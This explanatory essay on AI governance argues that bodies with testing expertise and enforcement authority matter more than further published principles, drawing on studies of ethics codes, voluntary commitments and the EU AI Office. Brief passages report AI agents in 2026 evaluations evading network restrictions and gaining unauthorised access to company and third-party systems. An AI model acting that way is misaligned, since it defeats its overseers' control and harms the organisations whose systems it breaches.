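# Building Institutions to Govern AI: Expertise, Authority and the Limits of Principles

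## Principles, institutions and how AI governance came to have both

AI governance consists of the rules, norms and organisations that governments, companies and international bodies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it began as statements of principle. In the second half of the 2010s, companies, ministries, universities and charities published well over a hundred documents saying that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and respectful of privacy. Organisations able to check whether anyone followed these principles came several years later. Britain opened a public institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the European Commission could not fine the developers of the most advanced models until August 2026.

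That lag is the background to the argument that building competent bodies now matters more than writing further principles. To judge this argument, readers need a few terms, some of which people in the field use loosely.

### The terms

A *principle* is a general statement of how people should build or use AI, with no procedure for applying it and no penalty for breaking it. One example is "AI systems should be transparent." Hardly anyone objects to it, but it doesn't specify whether a bank that screens loan applicants with AI should publish the source code, describe the training data, or just tell applicants that a machine is involved. It also doesn't specify who checks that the bank complies.

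An *institution*, in the everyday sense, is an organisation with a mandate, staff, a budget and procedures. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is an example. Political scientists often mean something wider: a set of rules and norms that shapes behaviour, even if no organisation runs it. In that sense, AI treaties, standards and declarations are institutional too. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe them as a "regime complex", meaning partly overlapping arrangements with no clear centre or hierarchy. Under the wider definition, however, a published list of principles is already an institution, so the advice to build institutions rather than write principles makes sense only if "institutions" means organisations.

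A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks its founders gave it and the limits on them. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023), the British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission required the institute to find things out, but did not mention licensing or punishing anyone.

*Expertise* is the body's own ability to find out and judge what AI systems and their developers do. An institute has expertise if its engineers can determine for themselves, rather than take the developer's word, whether a new model would help someone write malicious software. Much of this work is *evaluation*, the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, the AI Security Institute tests leading systems before companies release them.

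*Authority* is the recognised right to demand information, give orders or impose penalties. The European Commission's AI Office used this authority in August 2026, when it formally asked developers for information under the EU's AI law. Some bodies have had expertise without authority, and others the reverse.

*Soft rules* are guidance and commitments that are not legally binding, such as the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. *Hard rules* are enforceable laws, such as the EU's AI Act. Tallberg and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and note that soft rules can gain considerable force in practice.

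*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, translating and answering medical questions. The usual examples of frontier AI are the newest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it.

### The wave of principles, 2016 to 2019

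In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld felt she was hearing about a new set of AI principles "every other day". She was collecting them in browser tabs and printouts but could not tell how similar they were, she recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). She went on to lead one of the first studies of these documents.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. A later count by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, reached 200 documents, of which 129 dated from 2017 to 2019 and 61 from 2018 alone. Corrêa and colleagues suggest, without claiming to prove it, that scandals helped cause this increase. In 2016 journalists reported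 racial bias in COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and news broke that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising.

The documents overlapped a good deal. The table compares the five most common themes in the count of 84 documents with the figures from Fjeld's study of 36, as Corrêa and colleagues report them. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the rows match only roughly.

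| Theme | Share of 84 documents (Jobin and colleagues) | Share of 36 documents (Fjeld and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Avoiding harm; safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The privacy row shows how much these numbers depend on which documents a researcher includes. Still, there is real convergence, because the same themes rank near the top both times.

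Agreement on AI principles did not go very deep. Jobin and colleagues found no single principle in all 84 documents they reviewed, and substantial disagreement about what each principle meant, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On transparency, mainly data-protection offices and non-profits proposed audits, while mainly companies proposed technical fixes. On privacy, Fjeld's team compared a 2018 Chinese white paper, which treated AI as a way to gather more information about people than they had consented to give, with an Indian discussion paper, which called for the public to understand enough to consent properly. Both documents could be read as taking privacy seriously. Authorship was also uneven, as the United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34 of the 84 documents and no African or South American country had issued one on its own.

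Almost none of this was law. In the larger sample, 98% of the documents offered soft rules and 4.5% proposed anything stricter (a document could do both). The first figure partly reflects the search, which was for guidelines. Government documents are more telling, because governments can propose binding law and only 18.7% of their documents did. Only about 2% of all the documents contained tools for putting the principles into practice.

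### Early calls for a dedicated body

The idea that AI needed its own public body is older than the wave. In September 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed one for the United States. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) starts with Toyota drivers' reports of sudden acceleration. Some experts suspected the software, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road-safety agency had the authority to investigate but lacked people who could untangle the code, so the department asked NASA, whose engineers cleared Toyota's electronics in 2011. Calo argued that agencies could not routinely turn to NASA for this kind of help. The lack of expertise also extended beyond that one agency. Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in 2011, but its definition of "autonomous vehicle" was so broad that it covered ordinary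 cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to repeal it and write another.

Calo's commission would have advised other parts of government and made no rules, at least at first. Even that met resistance from the American libertarian magazine Reason, whose *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* countered Calo's good intentions with bureaucratic precedents.

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider creating a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The Parliament wanted the agency to have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts, who would monitor uses of robotics across sectors, identify standards and recommend regulation where needed. The same resolution proposed a charter with a code of conduct for robotics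 engineers, so at least one legislature asked for both principles and an institution and did not treat them as competing options.

The Parliament repeated the request in 2019. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) records that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 did not include a single supervisory agency. It also lists academic proposals from those years for an international regulatory agency and for a coordinating committee under the G20, the group of large economies. In the meantime, international organisations mostly produced more non-binding rules. Tallberg and colleagues, drawing on an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, report 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. An initiative in that inventory may be a recommendation or a declaration, and few came with inspectors.

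### From institutes to law

AI governance changed pace after the release of ChatGPT, which British ministers called a "Sputnik moment" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). They wrote that rapid progress had surprised them. The institute opened on 2 November 2023. It made permanent a Frontier AI Taskforce that had spent four months building a team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In the same announcement, the government described the institute as the first of its kind in the world and said that leading AI companies had agreed to work with it. Their agreement matters because an *AI safety institute*, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually has no power to regulate, so its access depends on what developers are willing to show it.

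Other governments copied the design quickly. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the American institute was founded the same month, and a network of institutes covering ten countries and the EU followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Authority came instead through the AI Office, which the Commission created by a decision of 24 January 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Office officially became operational on 2 August 2025. From that date, the AI Act required developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission of those models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. For a year, the Office could do little more than talk to developers about compliance. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August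 2026, almost nine and a half years after the Parliament requested an agency. They include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Office soon sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months of enforcement is too little to show whether it has changed how developers behave.

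### The claim, and two stronger ones

In its careful form, the argument for institutions is that principles are needed but do little without a body that can apply them.

The principle "avoid harm" appears in some form in most of the documents from the 2010s, but on its own it does not specify which harms count, how much testing is enough, or what happens to a company that skips the testing. The AI Act turns part of it into a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and sets out who must comply, when the duty starts and a fine. People with the necessary skills and powers then have to decide what the duty requires of a particular model, find out whether the developer has complied, and act if it has not. They also need the principle, because an office that could demand any document and recall any model, with no account of what it was protecting, would be worse than a list of good intentions.

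This is a weaker claim than "principles are useless". Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford data ethicist, argued that principles may be too vague to work and cannot guarantee ethical AI (Oxford Internet Institute, *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist*, 2019). Principles can still help without guaranteeing that result. The published principles gave legislators and companies on several continents a shared vocabulary, which they would otherwise have had to work out while drafting law. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 24 were for the issuers' own members or employees, and some of those may have changed how people worked with no outside body watching. Only evidence can settle whether they did, and the weaker claim could turn out to be wrong on this point.

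The careful version of the argument is that applying the principles requires a capable body, but not necessarily a new one. An existing regulator that hired the right engineers would do. A new body would not necessarily be an improvement. The road-safety agency in the Toyota case had a mandate and legal powers but still could not answer the question in front of it, and a new agency staffed the same way could not have answered it either. Stix warns against founding bodies in a hurry because they are hard to change once they exist, so a poor early design can limit what governments can do later. Stix also thinks that building from scratch may sometimes be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old organisation. Both points are compatible with the argument, which leaves open whether to create a new body or reform an existing one.

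## Why principles alone may not change conduct, and what a body adds

Whether a government founds a new body or repairs an old one, the case for having one rests on the same four premises:

1. A principle does not settle what to do in a particular case, so somebody has to turn it into specific requirements.
2. Developers who do this for themselves often have commercial reasons to choose a lenient reading, or to drop the principle once it becomes expensive.
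3. Publishing a principle does little by itself to counter those reasons.
4. An outside body that can find out what developers do, and can make a breach costly, does counter them.

The case for creating a body depends mostly on the empirical claim that publishing principles does little to change conduct. If a good code were enough to change how engineers and executives behave, governments would not need to hire inspectors.

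The argument now has supporters well outside the field. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI researchers at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He called this perhaps the most urgent challenge. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes an English version in which he asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". He did not argue that institutions would succeed where principles had failed, an argument that dates back to 2019.

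### Medicine and AI development

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that we should not expect principles to influence AI developers as they have influenced doctors. The principles that AI documents share closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. But medicine, he says, supports its principles with four things that AI development lacks. Some of these gaps have narrowed since he wrote.

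Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and they owe the patient a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to put that person's interests first. AI companies owe fiduciary duties to their shareholders, and the person whom a loan-scoring system turns down is usually not the customer. Ethical decisions in AI therefore become a contest between interests, while in medicine they are closer to a joint effort. This gap looks wider in 2026 than it did in 2019. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. These executives had principles but felt unable to act on them. The same paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August.

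Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 dealt only with professional conduct, and the profession rewrote it, often after something had gone badly wrong, until it covered many specific practices. Software engineers had short, abstract codes, and no comparable failure had forced them to spell out their duties. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. This may be a comparable failure, but it is far too early to say whether it will lead to more specific duties in AI, as research scandals did in medicine.

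Mittelstadt's third difference is that medicine has tested methods for turning a principle into a decision. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases help a doctor work out what "respect autonomy" means for a confused patient who refuses surgery. AI had nothing similar in 2019, but it now has the beginnings of a method for the most severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies assigning responsibilities through safety frameworks, outside testing and transparency reports. In a *safety framework*, a developer names the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous, the tests that would reveal them, and what the company will do if a model has them. Such a framework is closer than "avoid harm" to something an engineer can carry out.

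*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Checkable commitments are further off for fairness and explainability. Chatham House, a London policy institute, pointed out while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it when the data do not match the population, and that populations keep changing. A regulator therefore has trouble drawing a measurable line between acceptable and unacceptable bias.

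The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. Mittelstadt thought comparable mechanisms for AI were unlikely in the near term, a view that is now partly out of date. Less than seven years later, the European Commission can fine developers, and California requires large ones to publish their safety frameworks. But these duties fall on companies rather than individuals, and there is no licence to revoke because training a frontier model doesn't require one.

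Lawmakers have closed part of one of the four gaps, and companies have closed part of another. The conflict of aims remains, and it is the reason for wanting enforcement.

### What codes and commitments have done so far

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM, a large association of computing professionals, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure",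 in 11 situations based mostly on real dilemmas. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

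The experiment is good evidence only about what the text of a code adds to a general appeal to ethics, because the comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered. The samples were small enough to miss a modest effect. On a question about collecting user data, people with the code picked the first of the two options less often (28% against 44% of students, 31% against 39% of professionals), and a larger study might have confirmed these differences. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, in a questionnaire, with no manager waiting for the product.

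The students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards did answer differently. None of the 19 chose to write the cheating software, while students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to (p = 0.013). The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so the 19 may have been more attentive or more scrupulous to begin with. Still, they knew of a case that had cost Volkswagen some $30 billion, which is closer to knowing about enforcement than to knowing a principle.

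McNamara and colleagues list several studies in other occupations that found fewer unethical choices where a code was present, and others that found no effect. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites may explain the difference. It found that codes affected unethical behaviour when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them, but that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect.

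Companies' promises to governments are stronger than a code because each company makes them publicly and in its own name. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and reward outsiders who report flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024.

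All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with government, and no company met the one for helping citizens understand the technology. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to encourage reports from outsiders.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise quietly. The scores also don't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% against 41% for the rest, but they may well have had better habits before they signed. Two researchers scoring independently agreed on only 76% of the initial scores, partly because nobody had defined what would count as, for example, protecting children.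 The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments. So the study establishes only that, well over a year after most companies had signed, a careful outsider could not find out whether the commitments had worked. A body with access could have solved this problem.

A later promise is easier to check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 and afterwards, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These were all three Chinese signatories and five companies from elsewhere.

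The frameworks that developers did publish have since changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly report 64% of the changes that altered what a commitment required. The figure falls to 30% if naming the general type of commitment that changed counts as reporting it. Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of research. The next version dropped the number, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

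The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments that developers added. Counting those, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the material independently. The study also covers only the text of promises, so a company could weaken its wording and still test exactly as before. Even so, the announcements gave too favorable an impression, because developers left out weakenings more often than improvements (70% against 52%).

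*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) suggests why promises of this kind erode. Companies revise them unilaterally, no forum requires them to justify a safety decision, and when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others come under pressure to follow. California's law has not obviously fixed this. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework. In the few revisions that Zhu could compare, 60% of changes were unannounced before that date and 67% after. A developer can justify a change without listing what changed, so even a binding rule can fail if it requires the wrong thing.

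### Research on human subjects

Medicine offers a case in which the same field had principles without a body, and later had both.

In 1947, after the trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi Germany, the judges at Nuremberg set out ten rules for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first was that the subject must consent voluntarily. By then the US Public Health Service was fifteen years into a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which it observed several hundred Black men with syphilis, misled them about their condition and withheld treatment, even as penicillin was becoming the standard cure. The study continued for another 25 years, until a press report in 1972 caused an outcry. The code clearly prohibited what the researchers were doing, but no one in the United States had the job of applying it to them.

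Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act required institutions seeking federal money for research on people to have a review board, and it created a commission to work out the underlying principles. The commission's 1978 Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. Congress had therefore required the boards four years before the commission finished the principles.

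Before recruiting anyone for a study, such as a drug trial, a researcher submits a plan to a review board. The board applies respect for persons by reading the consent form and asking whether a patient would understand it. It applies beneficence by weighing the risks against the likely benefits. It applies justice by asking who will bear the risks, and whether the researcher picked them because they were poor or easy to reach. Federal rules allow the board to approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and to suspend a study that is already running. University officials cannot overturn a refusal, and a university that ignores these rules risks losing its federal funding.

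Principles and a board each make up for a weakness in the other. A board with the power to refuse research but no principles would have no shared grounds for refusing, and researchers would reasonably call its decisions arbitrary. After 1947, there were principles that should have protected the men in the Tuskegee study, but no board enforced them.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement the boards caused. Lawsuits, press attention and changing attitudes to race and medical authority came in the same years, and there is no comparison group of universities that adopted the principles alone. Boards also see much more of what researchers propose to do than of what they do afterwards.

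The parallel with AI also has limits. A drug trial has a plan, a starting date and participants who can decline. The people an AI model may harm have not enrolled in anything, and the harm may come from a use the developer never considered. The requirement that someone outside the project agree before a decision goes ahead does carry over. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that most AI laboratories lack this requirement, so outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They add that a later penalty is no substitute when a decision is irreversible, since control exists only if somebody can step in beforehand.

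### When breaking a rule pays

Where developers don't need a body's approval to proceed, the body has to rely on them expecting consequences if they break a rule. Some simple algebra, modelled on the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, helps show what that takes.

Suppose a developer gains an amount *G* by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing a product early. A body detects the breach with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. If the body misses the breach, the developer keeps *G*. If the body catches it, the developer keeps *G* but pays *F*. The average result of breaking the rule is therefore

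(1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × (*G* − *F*) = *G* − *p* × *F*.

Complying brings neither the gain nor the penalty, so its payoff is zero. A developer that cares only about money will comply when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*.

Expertise raises *p*, because skilled staff are more likely to notice that a test was skipped or rigged. Authority raises *F*. The figures below are invented, are in millions of dollars, and assume the breach is worth $10 million to the developer.

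| What the body has | Chance of detection (*p*) | Penalty (*F*) | Expected penalty (*p* × *F*) | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | No |
| Expertise only | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | No |
| Authority only | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | No |
| Both | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | Yes |

The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so the effect of improving one depends on the size of the other. If hiring engineers raises the chance of detection from 2% to 80%, the expected penalty rises by $0.78 million when the fine is $1 million, and by $78 million when the fine is $100 million. A government that pays for an excellent testing team but gives it no way to impose consequences gets very little deterrence, though it may benefit in other ways, for example from early warning.

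Expertise and authority are not quite interchangeable. A body whose largest fine is $1 million will never deter a breach worth $10 million, even if its staff are good enough to detect every breach. A legislature could in theory make up for poor detection with enormous fines. If the chance of detection were 2%, any fine above $500 million would deter the same breach. But laws cap fines, companies cannot pay more than they have, and a court will not think it fair to ruin the one offender in fifty that the regulator catches.

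*G* can also be larger than it looks. California and the EU both require developers to disclose information about the data they train models on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that full disclosure can give evidence to people who might sue or prosecute under copyright or privacy law. A developer that doesn't disclose saves the trivial cost of writing a document, but it also avoids those cases, which may be expensive. It may therefore rationally risk the penalty. A legislature that based the fine only on the cost of the paperwork would set it far too low.

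Of the many things the model leaves out, reputation is the easiest to add. If a developer that is exposed also loses customers or staff worth *R*, the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*. A body with no power to fine can therefore still have some effect, provided it can publish what it finds. Mittelstadt cautions, though, that a reputational threat lasts only as long as the public is paying attention.

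Conviction doesn't depend on the chance of getting caught. If *C* is how much breaking the rule would trouble the people in charge, they comply when *C* + *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*. Principles could help by raising *C*. The ACM experiment suggests that reading a code raises it very little, but training, workplace culture and colleagues who object may do more. Some people do act on conviction: in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". It would be a mistake to design a system that relies on everyone acting on conviction or that punishes those who do.

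The formula does not cover honest mistakes, for which expertise is useful even without the threat of punishment. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A larger fine would not have helped them understand it, but experienced outsiders looking at the same logs might have. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

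The formula also describes each developer in isolation, but *G* depends on what rivals do. A company that delays a release for safety tests loses more if its competitors skip theirs. A body that holds all of them to the same rule removes part of that loss, so companies that would prefer to be careful can be. This may be the most valuable thing a body could offer laboratories whose leaders say they cannot slow down alone, and it requires no assumption of bad faith. The rule works only where the body has authority, which in practice means within its own country's borders.

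### What principles are good for

None of this makes principles dispensable, and their defenders have a better case than the record of broken promises might suggest.

Principles supply the content of a mandate, as the Belmont Report did for review boards. Vague terms can be useful at this stage. Mittelstadt mostly worries about vagueness, but accepts that at best it leaves room to specify a requirement differently in different settings. "Fair" should probably mean something different in a parole decision than in a film recommendation.

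Voluntary commitments can also become law. In SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI, the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and that the state therefore needed mandatory reports. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces the finding. Lawmakers did not have to invent the framework, because companies had already tried it and lawmakers could see where it fell short. Critics of ethics-washing complain that published principles give politicians a reason to put off legislation. The same document can delay legislation at one time and inform it at another.

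Rosenbacke and colleagues base their strategy on this sequence. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to inspections of nuclear missile sites, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. So they ask laboratories to begin by publishing who has the power to stop a project, with contracts, an independent body and law to come afterwards. The plan is appealing because one company could start next week. The evidence for it is weaker than the number fifty suggests, because studying only mechanisms that became established can't show how many single rules never did.

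Published commitments also give critics something to measure companies against. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because the companies had put their promises in writing, and they found that Anthropic had gone further by keeping a public page that matched its commitments to its actions. A journalist or shareholder can make the same kind of comparison without any legal power, as long as the text doesn't change. Zhu warns that when a developer weakens a commitment without announcing it, an auditor who reads only the latest version will take the weaker promise as the standard.

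## What the body is for, and whether it must be new

A government that accepts the case for a capable body still has to decide what the body will do, which countries it will cover, and whether to create it or give the work to an existing organisation. Stix sorts these decisions along three axes. *Purpose* is what the body is for. *Geography* is who its members are and where it has jurisdiction. *Capacity* is the people and resources it has, such as computing power, data and test facilities.

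The axes constrain one another. Self-driving cars cross borders, so a body that sets test procedures for them works better with several member countries, whereas a system that one government uses in its own public services may need only a national body. An organisation that circulates papers between ministries doesn't need a computing cluster, but one that has to check companies' claims about their models does, because without its own tests it would have only the companies to rely on for what is technically possible.

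### Five roles

Stix gives most attention to purpose and describes four roles: coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator. She mentions a fifth, the enforcer, but leaves it outside the paper's scope. ("Developer" here means a developer of policy, not a company that builds AI.)

One example can show all five. The EU's AI Act relies partly on outside organisations to assess certain high-risk AI systems before companies sell them. Suppose these assessments are taking too long in half of Europe. A coordinator would bring the national authorities together to share what they know. An analyser would collect the figures, find that the delays affected one kind of system, and recommend more assessors for it. A policy developer would draft the plan, including which organisations should do the extra work and how to get them started. An investigator would check whether the faster assessors were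 being careless, and an enforcer would bar any careless ones from doing further assessments.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | A body that fills it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Members' separate rules, tests and plans | Shared definitions, joint work | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes |
| Analyser | Public data, company information, test results | Findings, forecasts, recommendations | UK AI Security Institute |
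| Policy developer | Known gaps in the rules | Proposals ready for adoption | European Commission |
| Investigator | Complaints, documents, access to systems | A finding on whether someone complied | EU AI Office |
| Enforcer | Evidence of a breach | An order, a fine or the loss of a licence | Central Bank of the UAE, for the firms it licenses |

A coordinating body mostly amplifies what its members already agree on. Proposals that depart from the common position lose support, and members with more money and staff have more influence over that position. Admitting more countries makes the body more representative, but it then takes longer to reach the shared understanding it needs before it can act. The founding members also set its first priorities, which gives them an advantage over countries that join later.

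A body that analyses depends on the information it can get. This matters little if it works from public data, but the AI Security Institute studies products whose owners decide what to show it. Whoever commissions an analysis can also steer it, even unintentionally, by choosing the question. Even a good analysis may change nothing if nobody has a duty to respond to it.

Stix wanted the policy developer to be independent of the government of the day, with a mandate that outlasts elections, so that it would propose measures that were needed as well as those that ministers wanted. Several governments have tried to create similar bodies, in the form of commissioners who speak for future generations in policymaking, but most of these efforts soon failed. The European Commission, by contrast, makes proposals that nobody in Brussels can ignore, but it is not an outsider. It explored the risks, supported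 the ethics guidelines and then wrote the AI Act proposal itself.

An investigator is much more useful if it can demand internal documents than if it has to ask for them. If it has to ask, it needs to stay on good terms with the organisations it is checking, which makes it harder to be impartial.

An enforcer can have ample powers and never use them because nobody notices the breaches. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 39 absolute bans relating to general-purpose AI, some of them still in draft. For 27 of them, the text named no way to detect a breach. Such bans typically appear in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters, which rely on bad publicity.

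One organisation can hold several roles. Combining them saves the time separate bodies would spend keeping one another informed, and an investigator that helped write a rule knows what complying with it involves. But Stix notes that a large organisation may adapt to new problems more slowly than a group of small ones.

### The agency Stix imagined and the office the EU created

Stix applied each role to a hypothetical European AI Agency. In 2021 she thought it fairly likely that the EU would have one within ten years. As a coordinator, the agency would have had the member states as founding members and helped them apply the AI Act consistently. As an analyser, it might have run an observatory that tracked AI systems and their supply chains. As a policy developer, it would have watched the technology and proposed additions to the Act's list of high-risk systems. As an investigator, it would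 have checked that the organisations assessing those systems kept to equally high standards. Stix mostly pictured the agency as independent of the Commission, the member states or both.

The AI Office arrived in less than three years, as a department of the Commission rather than a separate agency. It has the role that Stix left out. According to Schwab and colleagues, it can demand information from developers, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It also receives developers' reports of serious incidents. It therefore has more power than most of Stix's versions but is less independent, since the Commission both decides whether to fine AI companies and promotes Europe's AI industry.

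The subject matter also changed. Stix worked from the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which concentrated on high-risk uses. The Office's main powers concern general-purpose models, which became a political priority only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An agency founded promptly in 2021 would have hired people and written procedures for a somewhat different problem, though it would also have had several years' practice by now.

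### A new body or an old one

The AI Office is a new body within the European Commission. Many other governments have instead made existing bodies responsible for AI, and there are reasonable arguments for both approaches.

Founders can design a new body around the problem. They can hire people with AI expertise from the start, and the staff have no older duties to distract them. Stix suggests that creating a new body may even be quicker than reforming an old one.

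The first argument against creating a new body is cost. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that when several bodies cover similar ground, each has to pay for its own machine-learning specialists, who are in high demand. The bodies also have to agree on who is responsible for what, and sometimes fail to. In environmental policy, hundreds of international agreements overlap, and nobody has the authority to resolve conflicts between them. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to reduce. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment.

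To see which approach governments have favoured, Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. None hosts a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. A language model proposed most of the codings, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. When a full search found nothing, the team recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

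The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, only 22% of which were in binding law. The documents named 144 public bodies. Governments had created 31 of these specifically for AI. The other 113, nearly four in five, were older. Of those, 84 had since acquired a formal AI mandate and 29 dealt with AI without one. (The study's abstract refers to older mandates, but the detailed count is of older bodies.) The 144 included 53 ministries and departments, 33 sector regulators and only nine dedicated AI regulators.

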